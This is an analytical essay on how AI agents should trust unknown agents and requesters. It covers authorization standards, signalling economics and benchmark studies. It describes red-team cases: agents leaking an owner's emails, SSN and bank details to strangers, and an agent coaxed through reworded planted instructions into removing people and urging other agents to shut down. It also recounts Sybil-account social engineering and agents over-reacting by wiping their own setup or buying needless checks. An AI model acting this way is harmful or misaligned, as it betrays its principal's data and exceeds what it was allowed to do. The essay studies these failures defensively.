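A few agents became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One had only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data, but it gradually began posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and some newcomers adopted the norm before anyone had attacked them. This is encouraging, but the manifesto spread because agents repeated a peer's post, and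 the attacker's smear of an innocent agent spread through the forum in much the same way.

### Agents that obeyed people other than their owners

The agents on Microsoft's platform mostly dealt with each other. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes what happened when people made the requests. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break a handful of agents that ran on Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a model a memory, email, chat and control of a computer. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions, and everyone else was a "non-owner".

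Two of the agents did most of what a non-owner asked, including running commands, listing files and transferring data, even when the request had no evident purpose and did nothing for their owner. Both also agreed to remember all their conversations with the non-owner, so they kept a growing file on their owner's server for her benefit.

Another agent, Ash, gave away its owner's emails. A researcher complained that an email had gone missing, accused Ash of a privacy breach, said time was running out and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash returned the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which were unrelated to the researcher. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent the text of nine emails.

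A third agent, Jarvis, refused when a non-owner asked for the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails. When asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the number and the owner's bank account and medical details. Jarvis seems to have judged the request by how it sounded rather than by what Jarvis would be disclosing.

The agents did refuse some requests. Ash refused to forge an email sender's address, even when the researcher insisted it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis refused to alter stored emails directly, although it had the technical means. In another test, an agent rejected more than 14 variations on messages with fake signs of authority. The agents tended to refuse requests that resembled well-known attacks and to grant those that resembled ordinary office work. They apparently judged requests by whether they looked harmful. It would have been better to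 consider whether granting them would benefit their owner.

They did rank their owners above other people. A researcher whom Ash had named in a public post demanded a series of amends, and Ash eventually agreed to leave the chat server altogether. It spent more than an hour promising to go. Then its owner told it that the server was its own and that it could throw out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash agreed at once to stay. The owner's word settled the matter, but until he spoke, Ash had treated a stranger's demand as binding. (In a separate test, Ash took a stranger for its owner because of a display name, which is a failure to check authority rather than a failure to rank it.)

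Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures rather than measuring how common they are, and they worked in conditions that made failure likely. According to OpenClaw's security advice, its agents are not meant to serve several people at once. The researchers also gave the agents broader access than the default settings allow. The owners had started by having the agents introduce themselves to members of the lab, so an agent had some reason to think it was there to help the people who wrote to it. That reason did not apply to requests from people outside the lab, whom the owners had never mentioned.

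### Which requests should the agent grant?

An agent that takes no orders from strangers can still work out when doing what they ask would serve its principal, and do it then. An agent that refused every request would be useless, and Askell and colleagues insist that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe. Buying and selling, for example, consist largely of requests, and a purchasing agent that wouldn't say how many parts it needed would never get a quotation.

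Suppose the purchasing agent estimates a 0.53 chance that the supplier's agent is honest, as calculated earlier for a stranger who asks for account details. The table applies the break-even formula, L / (G + L), to five requests the sender might make. The gains and losses are invented and use the same scale as before.

| Request | Gain if the sender is honest | Loss if it is hostile | Chance of honesty needed |
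|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many parts the company needs | 10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Give an address for a free sample | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Pay half of the order in advance | 10 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Send the account details | 10 | 190 | 0.95 |
| Reveal the most the company would pay | −20 | 5 | none is enough |

At 0.53, the agent should grant the first two requests and refuse the rest. It can tell the sender how many parts it needs, because an honest supplier can't quote without the number and a thief can do little with it. It can also give an address for the sample, provided it is the warehouse's public address and not an employee's home.

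Many honest suppliers ask for half the payment in advance, and the agent might well agree to this after learning more, but for now the possible loss is too large.

The highest price is different because the purchasing agent should keep it secret even from a supplier it trusts completely. The supplier's honesty doesn't make it a principal, and it still wants to be paid more, so it has good reason to use the figure.

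The table overstates the case for sending the account details because it leaves out another way to get the discount. An honest supplier could take it off the next invoice. Sending the details gains the company nothing over that alternative, so it would not be justified even if the supplier were certain to be honest. Many requests combine something the sender wants with a particular way of providing it, and the agent can often agree to the first while refusing the second. Here, it could accept the discount and ask for it to be applied to the invoice, which would not harm an honest supplier.

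Some requests are riskier than they look. If the supplier's agent asks for a copy of last month's correspondence, the purchasing agent should read it before sending it, because it may contain the account details. If the supplier's agent asks for delivery records from the warehouse's agent, the purchasing agent should say that it is requesting them for the supplier's agent. Otherwise the warehouse's agent will treat it as a colleague's request, as the target in Microsoft's test did.

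Requests for more caution are usually easier to grant. Askell and colleagues advise Claude to be less wary of an unverified instruction if it asks for safer behavior, because Claude would often be willing to follow it whoever sent it. If the supplier's agent asks the company not to put card numbers in emails, the purchasing agent can agree without knowing who is asking. But this holds only when the precaution itself does little harm. When a non-owner asked Ash to protect a secret she had emailed to it, Ash wiped its own email setup, which its owner had to reinstall, and the email with the secret was still on the mail provider's server.

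A more serious objection to judging requests on their merits is that a hostile agent can keep changing how a request looks until one version works. One of the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the online document containing the rules, and he later added instructions to it. Ash refused to follow them about half the time. After each refusal the researcher reworded the instructions, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied every time. It tried to get other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the server. Even if each attempt had been an independent coin toss, five attempts would have given the researcher a 97% chance of at least one success, and his attempts presumably got better with practice.

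The purchasing agent therefore needs limits that no counterpart can talk it out of. OpenAI's Model Spec provides for a "scope of autonomy", a record of which tools an agent may use, how much it may spend and when it must stop. Only the original user or developer can approve a wider scope, and the agent must stay within the approved scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. Such limits let the agent consider requests with an open mind. The company could also keep the account details out of the agent's reach, so that no message, however persuasive, could get the agent to send them.

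## Checking whom an agent represents and what it may do

The purchasing agent can refuse to send the account details no matter who asks, but before relying on the discount, it needs to know whether the sender is authorised to make offers for the supplier. If the company orders 1,000 parts at the lower price and the supplier then denies having authorised the offer, the company must pay full price, do without the parts or dispute the price.

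### Four questions about the sender

The purchasing agent might want to know which software sent the message, who runs that software, whom it acts for, and what that principal has allowed it to do. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

Proof that the sender is a well-known sales program doesn't show whom it represents, because thousands of firms may use the same program and a thief can rent a copy. If a hosting company confirms that the program runs on its servers, the purchasing agent knows whom to call when something goes wrong, but the sender could represent any of the company's customers, and there may be hundreds. If the supplier confirms that the sender is its agent, the purchasing agent knows whom the sender represents but still doesn't know whether the sender may offer 10% off or only 2%.

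A seller can also know what an agent is allowed to do without knowing whom it represents. For example, a bank could certify that an agent may spend up to $5,000 without naming the customer, and that would often be all the seller needs. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, makes the same point about authority in general. She adds that engineers have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. This matters when an attacker has hijacked one copy and the others still work properly.

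Diplomats also separate some of these questions. Credentials show whom an envoy represents, and a document called "full powers" shows what the envoy may sign.

### A signed permission, step by step

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes how to delegate authority to an agent using existing internet standards. The main one is OAuth 2.0, which already lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. For the supplier's offer, the scheme would work roughly as follows.

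A sales manager signs in to the supplier's authorization server, which issues permissions, and approves what the sales agent may do. For example, the manager might let it offer this customer up to 10% off one order until six o'clock. The server sends the agent a one-time code, which the agent exchanges for a token after proving its identity. The token is a short signed file that identifies the agent, its principal and the intended recipient, and specifies what the agent may do and when the permission expires.

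The scope can easily be too broad. A manager in a hurry might approve "sales", which could also let the agent issue refunds and change delivery addresses. Kasselman and colleagues leave open how to turn a task described in ordinary language into precise permissions, which is much of the difficulty. The manager could instead approve every action separately, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" by reflex.

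**Presenting.** The agent sends the token with its offer. Anyone who copies an ordinary "bearer" token can use it. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a token in a log file or crash report and uses it for a new transaction with a larger amount. A safer design ties the token to a private key that only the agent holds and uses to sign each message. A copied token is then useless by itself, but a thief who also steals the key can impersonate the agent until its credentials expire or the supplier cancels them.

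Kasselman and colleagues also insist on keeping credentials away from the language model. The program around the model does the signing, so an attacker can't use prompt injection to make the model reveal the key.

The purchasing agent's software checks the signature with the supplier's public key, which it must have obtained from somewhere other than the message. It confirms that the company is the intended recipient, that the scope covers a 10% discount and that the token has not expired. Then it checks that the permission has not been cancelled, either by querying the supplier's server or by relying on a subscription to cancellation notices.

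If nobody checks whether a token has been cancelled, an agent can keep using a spending limit that its principal has since lowered, as in Reid and colleagues' example. The old limit can stay in use until the token expires, which could take a day with a 24-hour token but at most five minutes with a five-minute one.

These checks are harder between companies that have never dealt with each other. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, points out that the receiving company usually has no prior agreement with the company that issued the authority. It also covers agents that pass jobs to other agents. If the sales agent may offer only 10%, the agent it passes the job to should never be able to offer 15%. Most existing tokens don't let an outsider confirm this limit, so the outsider has to trust the issuer to enforce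 it.

A hijacked agent can pass all of these checks. Suppose an attacker emails the supplier's genuine sales agent with hidden instructions to collect customers' account details. The agent then writes to the company with a valid signature and a current token. The scope gives some protection, because permission to offer discounts doesn't cover collecting account details, and the purchasing agent can notice the mismatch. But if the attacker only wants the agent to give every customer the maximum discount it is allowed to offer, these checks won't reveal the attack.

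Even valid papers don't turn the sender's requests into orders.

### Other kinds of evidence

Many unknown agents will have no such token, or will have one from an issuer the company doesn't know. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six grounds for one agent to trust another.

| Ground for trust | What it can show | How a hostile agent gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | What the agent wants others to believe about it | It lies |
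| Endorsement | That an issuer vouched for a particular fact | It deceives the issuer, or uses a credential that the issuer should have withdrawn |
| Cryptographic proof | That a certain key signed a message, or that a certain program ran unaltered | It proves only its good actions, or runs a harmful program correctly |
| Staked money | That misconduct will cost the agent's backer money if an arbiter detects it | It steals more than the stake, or colludes with the arbiter |
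| Reputation | How earlier partners rated the agent | It uses Sybil identities to praise itself, or behaves well until a large deal |
| Built-in constraints | That certain actions are out of the agent's reach, whatever it intends | It breaks out, or misuses an action that the constraints allow |

An agent's description of itself is useful because it can include facts that others need but no outside authority could keep certifying, such as which parts a seller has in stock today. But a signature on the description shows only who made it, not whether it is true.

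A language model can claim any qualification, but an endorsement is harder to fake because the model can't produce the certifier's signature. People may still read too much into an endorsement. For example, a workplace safety certificate isn't evidence that a supplier delivers on time.

Cryptographic proofs give the most certainty, but about the narrowest facts. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, can show that an agent followed a rule about personal data without revealing the data. Hu and Rong stress that such proofs guarantee integrity but not alignment. For example, an agent can prove that it carried out a harmful policy exactly as written.

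A stake deters theft only if the thief expects to lose more than the theft brings in. If a thief can take 190 and the stake is 100, the thief gains 90 even when the arbiter always catches it. If the arbiter catches half of all thefts, the stake must exceed 380 to make stealing a loss on average. A small, honest supplier may not have 380 to lock up, the same problem Friedman and Resnick found with entry fees.

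Reputation is slow to reflect a change in an agent's behavior. An agent with a thousand satisfied partners can fall for a prompt injection in its next conversation, and its rating won't drop until afterwards.

Hu and Rong call constraints a substitute for trust. Constraints don't show that an agent is trustworthy, and they help the purchasing company only if the company, or someone it trusts, controls them. The company can limit what a visiting agent does inside its own ordering system, but it can't inspect the limits on an agent that runs on a stranger's servers.

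Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism is enough and that the evidence an agent demands should depend on the possible harm. A public question might need only a self-description, while a large payment would need proofs and a stake. This fits the thresholds calculated earlier, which rose with the possible loss. Their comparison is conceptual, though, and gives no failure rates, so a company couldn't use it to work out how much each kind of evidence is worth.

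### When the principal is hidden

Courts dealt with hidden principals long before software agents existed. Desai and Riedl summarise the American common law on them in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). When an agent names its principal and acts with authority, the contract is between the principal and the third party. Lawyers call the principal "unidentified" if the third party knows that there is a principal but not who it is, and "undisclosed" if the third party thinks the agent is acting for itself.

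In both cases the agent becomes a party to the contract alongside the principal. A seller who can't look into the principal's finances has presumably relied on the agent to perform, so the law lets the seller hold the agent to the deal. The rule also gives agents a good reason to say whom they represent.

One form of authority is actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believes its principal wants, including wishes the principal never stated. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose boss says only that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant probably has authority to pay $150 for a courier, even though the post office would charge $75.

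The doctrine of apparent authority protects third parties, who usually can't see an agent's instructions. It binds a principal if the principal's own words or conduct led the third party to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. If the supplier has told customers that its sales agent handles discounts, a private 2% limit on discounts would not normally release the supplier from the agent's 10% offer. But an agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it, so a thief who uses the supplier's name does not bind the supplier. The purchasing agent should therefore look for something the supplier itself has said or done, such as a confirmation from the address on file.

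If the supplier is not bound, the company may have a claim against the agent. Someone who makes a contract on another's behalf implicitly warrants that they have the power to do so. If they lack that power, they generally owe the third party damages, which can include the profit it expected from the deal. The claim fails if the third party knew that the agent lacked authority, or if the agent made clear that it gave no such warranty.

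These remedies assume that the agent is a person or company with money. Nobody can collect damages from a program, and Desai and Riedl point out that software does not consent to act for a principal or fear a lawsuit. The company would have to pursue whoever is behind the program, which can work when that business is known. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents. But a company that has paid an unknown principal's program may find nobody to sue.

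Desai and Riedl prefer preventing the problem to litigating it. A seller can build its ordering system to accept no order until the buyer's agent has identified its principal and stated the extent of its authority. A human agent can skip these disclosures and risk the consequences, but a program that omits a required field cannot complete the order.

### Standards in late 2026

Engineers have most of the components for checking agents' authority, but few finished standards that put them together. By September 2026, WIMSE, an IETF working group on the identity of running programs, had adopted the proposal by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with the group's own draft, according to the IETF's datatracker. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, which can still change a great deal. WIMSE has also been preparing a more basic specification of the credentials. In July,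 its editors were still dealing with comments on details and hoped to finish before the November meeting in San Francisco, according to IETF notes.

Flanagan reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at that meeting. A joint session of WIMSE and the OAuth group discussed the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers, including whether they identify a program or one running copy. Another session concerned AUDIT, a proposal for tracing delegation between agents. Kühlewind had requested a session on it in May (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026), and the IETF declined that request in July. A related draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), aims to let an auditor reconstruct the chain from a user's intent to an agent's action.

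Under A2A, a protocol Google introduced for communication between agents, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" with its identity, skills and contact details. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that under version 1.0, signing the card is optional, but clients should verify any signature. The signer first puts the card into a standard form so that differences in spacing don't affect the check. Any later change to the contents makes the check fail.

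The Agentic AI Foundation describes a verifier that fetches the signer's public key from an address given with the signature. If the verifier accepts any address, an attacker can sign a false card, give the address of their own key and pass the check. Each operator therefore needs its own list of trusted signers, and a purchasing company would have to decide how a new supplier gets onto it.

Payment protocols specify in more detail what the principal allowed. AP2, from Google, PayPal and others, uses signed "mandates" that record information such as a spending cap, the contents of the shopping cart and whether a human was present. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides public registries of agents' identities, ratings and independent checks on their work. Hu and Rong note that the registries protect nobody unless counterparties insist on using them.

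The US government is at an earlier stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, asked for views on a possible demonstration of how identity standards apply to agents. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a November talk by NIST's Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The notice calls the demonstration planned, but in November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still called it potential and was collecting comments. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" is the page's new term for AI, short for "super intelligence".)

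Consumers' agents will probably be the hardest to identify. NIST observes that people often give an agent their own password, so the business it deals with may not be able to tell the agent from its user. Credentials that would link an agent to its user without a shared password are still in early development.

### Identity does not reveal intent

Reyzelman (2026) objects in *Intent, Not Identity* that the identity systems now being built will show who an agent is but not whether to deal with it. The hijacked sales agent could pass an identity check, and so could a real company that plans to cheat.

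A valid credential should reassure the purchasing agent less when more hostile agents can also present one. The odds that the stranger who asked for account details was honest had fallen to 9 to 8. If 90% of honest agents can present valid credentials but only 5% of hostile ones can, presenting them multiplies those odds by 18 and raises the probability of honesty to about 0.95. That is enough for the advance payment considered earlier, which needed 0.83. If 25% of hostile agents can present valid credentials, because they have stolen keys or hijacked honest firms' agents, the probability reaches only 0.80 and the payment is again too risky.

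Hu and Rong accept that a verified identity is not the same as trustworthiness, but reply that nobody can trace or remedy misconduct without one. Knowing who a supplier is can reduce the loss from cheating even when it doesn't change the estimate of the supplier's honesty. The advance payment put 50 at risk for a gain of 10. If the company could recover 40 of that 50 from an identified supplier, the loss would fall to 10 and the threshold to 0.5. A verified identity also stops a cheat from escaping a bad record by changing names. These benefits are smaller when the identified party has itself been hijacked, though the company still knows whom to warn.

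### Identifying agents can expose people

Flanagan worries most that identifying agents will reveal too much about their users. A record of visits to airline websites suggests that someone is planning a trip. An agent's instructions might also reveal that the traveller has a medical condition, a spending limit and a job interview their employer doesn't know about. If several services can recognise the same agent or user, they can combine what each has learned.

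Companies can also reveal secrets when their agents prove what they are allowed to do. If a purchasing agent shows a seller its mandate to spend up to $20,000, the seller learns how much it could ask for.

One reply is that a counterpart seldom needs everything a credential could contain. Kasselman and colleagues recommend tokens that contain as little personal information as possible and are each valid for one recipient and a short time. A token can also be a meaningless string that the recipient sends to the issuing server to be interpreted. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), another proposal submitted to the IETF, would let an A2A agent reveal only selected parts of a signed card. The purchasing agent could then show that its mandate covers an $8,000 order without revealing the $20,000 limit, if the issuer had included a statement saying so.

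Even with selective disclosure, two sellers who see the same signed card can compare signatures and work out that they have met the same agent. The demand for accountability also conflicts with privacy. Kasselman and colleagues want tamper-evident logs that record the agent, the user it acted for and what it tried to do, but someone could use those logs to reconstruct a person's activities.

Hu and Rong would allow pseudonyms when little is at stake. When more is at stake, they would require a link to a legal entity or a pseudonym with some form of recourse. Friedman and Resnick imagined an intermediary that issues one name per person without learning whose it is, which would protect privacy better. But if nobody can connect the name to a person, a cheated counterpart has nobody to sue, so it would be sensible to ask for a deposit.

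## Checking what an unknown agent says

Suppose the purchasing agent has confirmed that the message came from the supplier's sales agent, and that this agent is authorized to offer discounts. The sales agent then says that stocks are running low and that the company will need 600 parts next year. Its credentials don't show whether either claim is true. The purchasing agent can judge the claims by what the sales agent stands to gain from them, or it can spend resources on checking them.

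### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the receiver can't verify it. How much it tells the receiver depends on what the sender wants. If the sales agent says its truck will come to the north gate, the purchasing agent can believe it, because both sides want the parts delivered. If a stranger claims to represent a longstanding supplier and asks for the account details, the purchasing agent learns nothing from the claim, because a thief would say the same. Wolitzky (2024) gives the general result in *Lecture 4*, from an economics course at MIT. When the receiver can only answer yes or no, and the sender wants a yes whatever the truth is, cheap talk conveys nothing, because every sender would use whichever message was most likely to get a yes.

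Most business falls between these cases. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a sender can convey when its interests partly overlap with the receiver's. Suppose the sales agent knows how many parts the company will need, with any number from 0 to 1,000 equally likely. The company wants to order exactly that many, and the supplier wants the company to order 120 more. If the company believed whatever number it heard, the sales agent would add 120. If the company learned to subtract 120, the sales agent would add 240, so no exact number stays believable.

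A vaguer statement can be believable. Suppose the sales agent says only whether the company needs more or fewer than 260 parts. The company orders the average of the range, which is 130 after "fewer" and 630 after "more". When the true number is 260, the supplier would like an order of 380, which is equally far from 130 and 630. It prefers the order of 130 if the true number is lower and 630 if it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

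With a smaller bias, the sales agent could divide the scale more finely. Each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias b (here the lengths are 260 and 740, a difference of 480), so N ranges fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1,000. A supplier that wants 10 extra parts can use up to seven ranges, and one that wants 80 extra can use up to three. If it wants 250 or more extra, only one range fits and the company learns nothing. Communication can fail even when the two sides' interests overlap. If the company ignores everything it hears, the sales agent has no reason to choose its words carefully, and neither side gains by changing its behavior alone.

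Even a seller that always wants a sale can say something useful when it has two products. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a buyer will take at most one of two goods, and the seller earns the same from either. The seller can credibly say which is better because it gains nothing by naming the wrong one. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The purchasing agent could therefore give some weight to a supplier's claim that "the steel bracket will suit you better than the aluminium one", unless the supplier makes more money on steel.

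An agent would have to think about a supplier's profit margins to notice that the supplier has a reason to lie, and language models may not do so unprompted. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes simulated markets in which expert sellers know better than the buyers what the buyers need. The language-model buyers held out for low prices instead of using the sellers' markups to work out which sellers had a reason to lie. Holding out limited their losses from dishonest sellers but did not help them find honest ones.

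Language models have been more open as senders than they needed to be. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight models in the position of the sales agent and collected 39,569 messages. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias, even when the researchers told them to maximise their own payoff. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. The four reasoning models could often state the correct ranges when told how many there should be, so inability doesn't explain their openness.

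The experiment offers limited reassurance to an agent dealing with strangers, because the receiver was a statistical program fitted to past messages for which the true answers were known. The purchasing agent has no such record for a stranger. The senders would also have done worse against that program by being vague than they did by being open, so the experiment doesn't show how these models behave when vagueness benefits them.

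### Signals that cost liars more

A signal can carry more information than cheap talk if it costs a liar more than an honest sender. Suppose the unknown supplier's agent offers to send 20 free parts before the company pays anything. Sending them costs an honest supplier with a full warehouse 2, while a thief, who has no parts, must buy them for 15. If the parts would win a trial order on which a cheat could make 10, the thief would lose money by sending them. If they would win the account details, which are worth 190 to the thief, the thief would profit. The signal works only when sending it would cost a liar more than the lie would earn and an honest sender can still afford it.

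*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range. At the other end is verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold information but can't falsify it. In between, lying is possible but has a cost. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, found that as this cost shrinks, the outcome comes arbitrarily close to that of cheap talk. A long, well-informed letter about the company's machines was once a modest signal of seriousness because it took someone an afternoon to write. A language model can write one in seconds, so the reader can now learn very little about the sender from it.

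Engineers are trying to make agents' messages easier to verify. *PCM* (2026) takes the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order. Since a lying agent can sign its lie, the proposal sends the requesting agent's actions through a separate service that it can't control, which records them in a log it can't edit. The agent attaches the relevant records to its request. The paying agent can then check that the events behind the request happened, provided it trusts whoever runs the service, but an unknown agent may well run its own.

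When one fact can be verified, an agent can still mislead about others. In the simulated markets, one version of the rules stopped sellers from charging for a service they had not provided. Sellers could still provide the wrong service, and the rule brought little benefit overall.

### When a check is worth its price

A check is worth making when the expected improvement in the agent's decision is worth more than the resources the check uses. As before, p is the chance that the counterpart is honest, G is the possible gain and L is the possible loss. A perfect check lets the agent deal only with honest counterparts, which is worth pG on average. Without the check, the agent can expect pG − (1 − p)L if it goes ahead and 0 if it declines. The agent should therefore spend no more on the check than the difference between pG and the better of these two, which is the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L.

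If the purchasing agent is 90% sure of the sender, with 10 to gain and 190 to lose, a perfect check is worth 9. If it can lose only 10, the same check is worth 1. A check is worth most at the break-even probability, where the decision is hardest, and its value falls towards zero as the agent becomes sure either way. With 190 to lose, the check is worth 9.5 at a probability of 0.95 but only 1.9 at 0.99.

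Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose 80% of honest agents and 20% of hostile ones pass a check. If the odds of honesty start at 9 to 1, a pass raises them to 36 to 1 and a failure lowers them to 9 to 4. An agent that would gain 10 from dealing with an honest agent should go ahead after a pass if it could lose less than 360 to a hostile one, and after a failure if it could lose less than 22.5. The check is useless when the possible loss is below 22.5 or above 360, because the agent will deal in the first case and decline in the second whatever the result. Between those limits, the check can be worth making. At a possible loss of 190, for example, it adds 3.4 to the agent's expected gain.

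*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this pattern for an agent deciding whether to rely on something it stored earlier. People are likely to miss that a check can be useless when the stakes are high, because a large possible loss seems like the best reason to check. Such a loss is a good reason to look for a better check, but asking a thief a few more questions won't make it safe to send the account details.

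### How well do models choose their checks?

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether language models follow this rule. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner or pay for a backup. The prompts gave all the probabilities and prices, so the researchers could calculate the best choice for each decision.

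In one scenario, an archive team could test a junior source for 0.30. The test reduced expected later losses by 0.046, so buying it raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Six of the seven models bought it.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model made all three decisions correctly. The other columns come from 74 scenarios that opened with a choice of whether to test a partner. Testing was a waste in 32 of them and worthwhile in 42.

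| Model | All three decisions correct | Needless tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

(DeepSeek and Qwen lost some marks by giving answers that the scoring program couldn't read.)

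Six models bought a total of 108 needless tests. Of these, 61 would have had no benefit even if they had been free, because they could make the model more certain about its partner but could not change what it should do next. In a company that pays for every check, this habit would waste money without making anything safer.

The models were worse at learning from ordinary work. In one scenario, a model could follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both was better at first by 0.023, but it would reveal only whether at least one route had worked. Following one adviser showed whether that adviser was any good, which saved 0.60 over the whole task. In 15 such scenarios, Sol made the better first choice every time, Sonnet once and Haiku never. Sonnet chose correctly in all seven comparable scenarios where an explicit audit gave the same kind of information,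 so it seems to have recognised a check more easily when it was labelled as one. The purchasing agent can also use a small order as a check, which may be cheaper than an investigation because the company also gets the parts.

Some models reacted to evidence in the right direction but went too far. The best choice was to keep the ordinary contract after a partner passed a quality check and to switch to a contract that paid for performance after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and an even more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure.

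### Checking less as trust grows

An agent that deals with the same counterpart repeatedly can check less as the counterpart's record improves. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured whether models do this in an escape-room game for four agents. Each agent can solve one of four puzzles, and the team needs all four answers for a password. In every round, an agent can pass, pay a coin to check another agent's puzzle, or submit a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random.

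Three of the agents ran on the model being tested, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it was right. Because some models check more than others by default, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. Checking less than that version did indicated trust. The last column of the table covers the runs in which the scripted agent failed at least once.

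| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, reliable partner | Reduction | Survival with a failing partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 76% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 73% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 58% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 41% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 8% | 44% |

Four models cut their checks by about 60 to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly trusted its partner and had the lowest score in every condition. Rounds in which nobody submitted a password caused 99% of its agents' deaths, and wrong passwords caused 1%. Suspicion did more harm here than misplaced trust, but the game made that likely, because hesitating could be fatal and agents couldn't walk away. Indecision caused most deaths for every model, including 68% for GPT-5.1. Flash was also one of the two smaller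 models and may have played badly for other reasons.

After a partner failed, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed their extra checks at that partner, while the two Claude models rechecked the whole team. After two failures in consecutive games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner that had failed. When the two failures were four games apart, it aimed only 24% there, about the same as after a single failure, although the second of these failures was more recent. Opus showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with 53% after consecutive failures and 37% after spaced ones. Chen suggests that the models carried forward a brief account of their partner that treated two failures in a row as a pattern, but not two scattered ones. The samples are small, with ten runs per schedule of failures.

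Both studies mainly concern partners that make mistakes without gaining from them. Chen's scripted agent had no aims of its own, and Chu and Huang's partners mostly succeeded or failed at stated rates. A hostile agent can choose when to fail. It would do better to spread out its cheating if its target reacts like Sonnet, and to behave well until the checks have nearly stopped if the target reacts like GPT-5.1.

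The purchasing agent should therefore keep checking some deliveries, unpredictably, even from a good supplier. Suppose a supplier could gain 20 by sending substandard parts, but would gain nothing and lose future business worth 60 if caught. If the agent checks a random quarter of deliveries, a supplier that cheats breaks even on average, since 0.75 × 20 equals 0.25 × 60. If the agent checks slightly more, cheating loses money on average. This deters only a supplier with future business to lose. Against a thief, the company would have to check every delivery before paying.

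### When the attacker supplies the witnesses

Asking other agents to confirm a claim takes little effort, but an attacker can control the agents that confirm it. Microsoft Research had an attacker register three accounts with official-sounding names on its internal platform of over 100 agents. Each account wrote to the same target, in different words, about an audit that did not exist, and named the other two as independent co-auditors who could confirm it, so a target that contacted them would be asking the attacker again.

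Many agents complied. One heard from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had corresponded with, a summary of each conversation, and the times and numbers of messages. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Some agents refused, and one said that several accounts making the same claim did not prove their authority. The timing was also a possible warning sign, since three auditors working separately would rarely write within eight seconds of each other.

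The three accounts were Sybil identities, which are probably common on open platforms. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is about 88 agents per person, though some people may have had honest reasons for running several.

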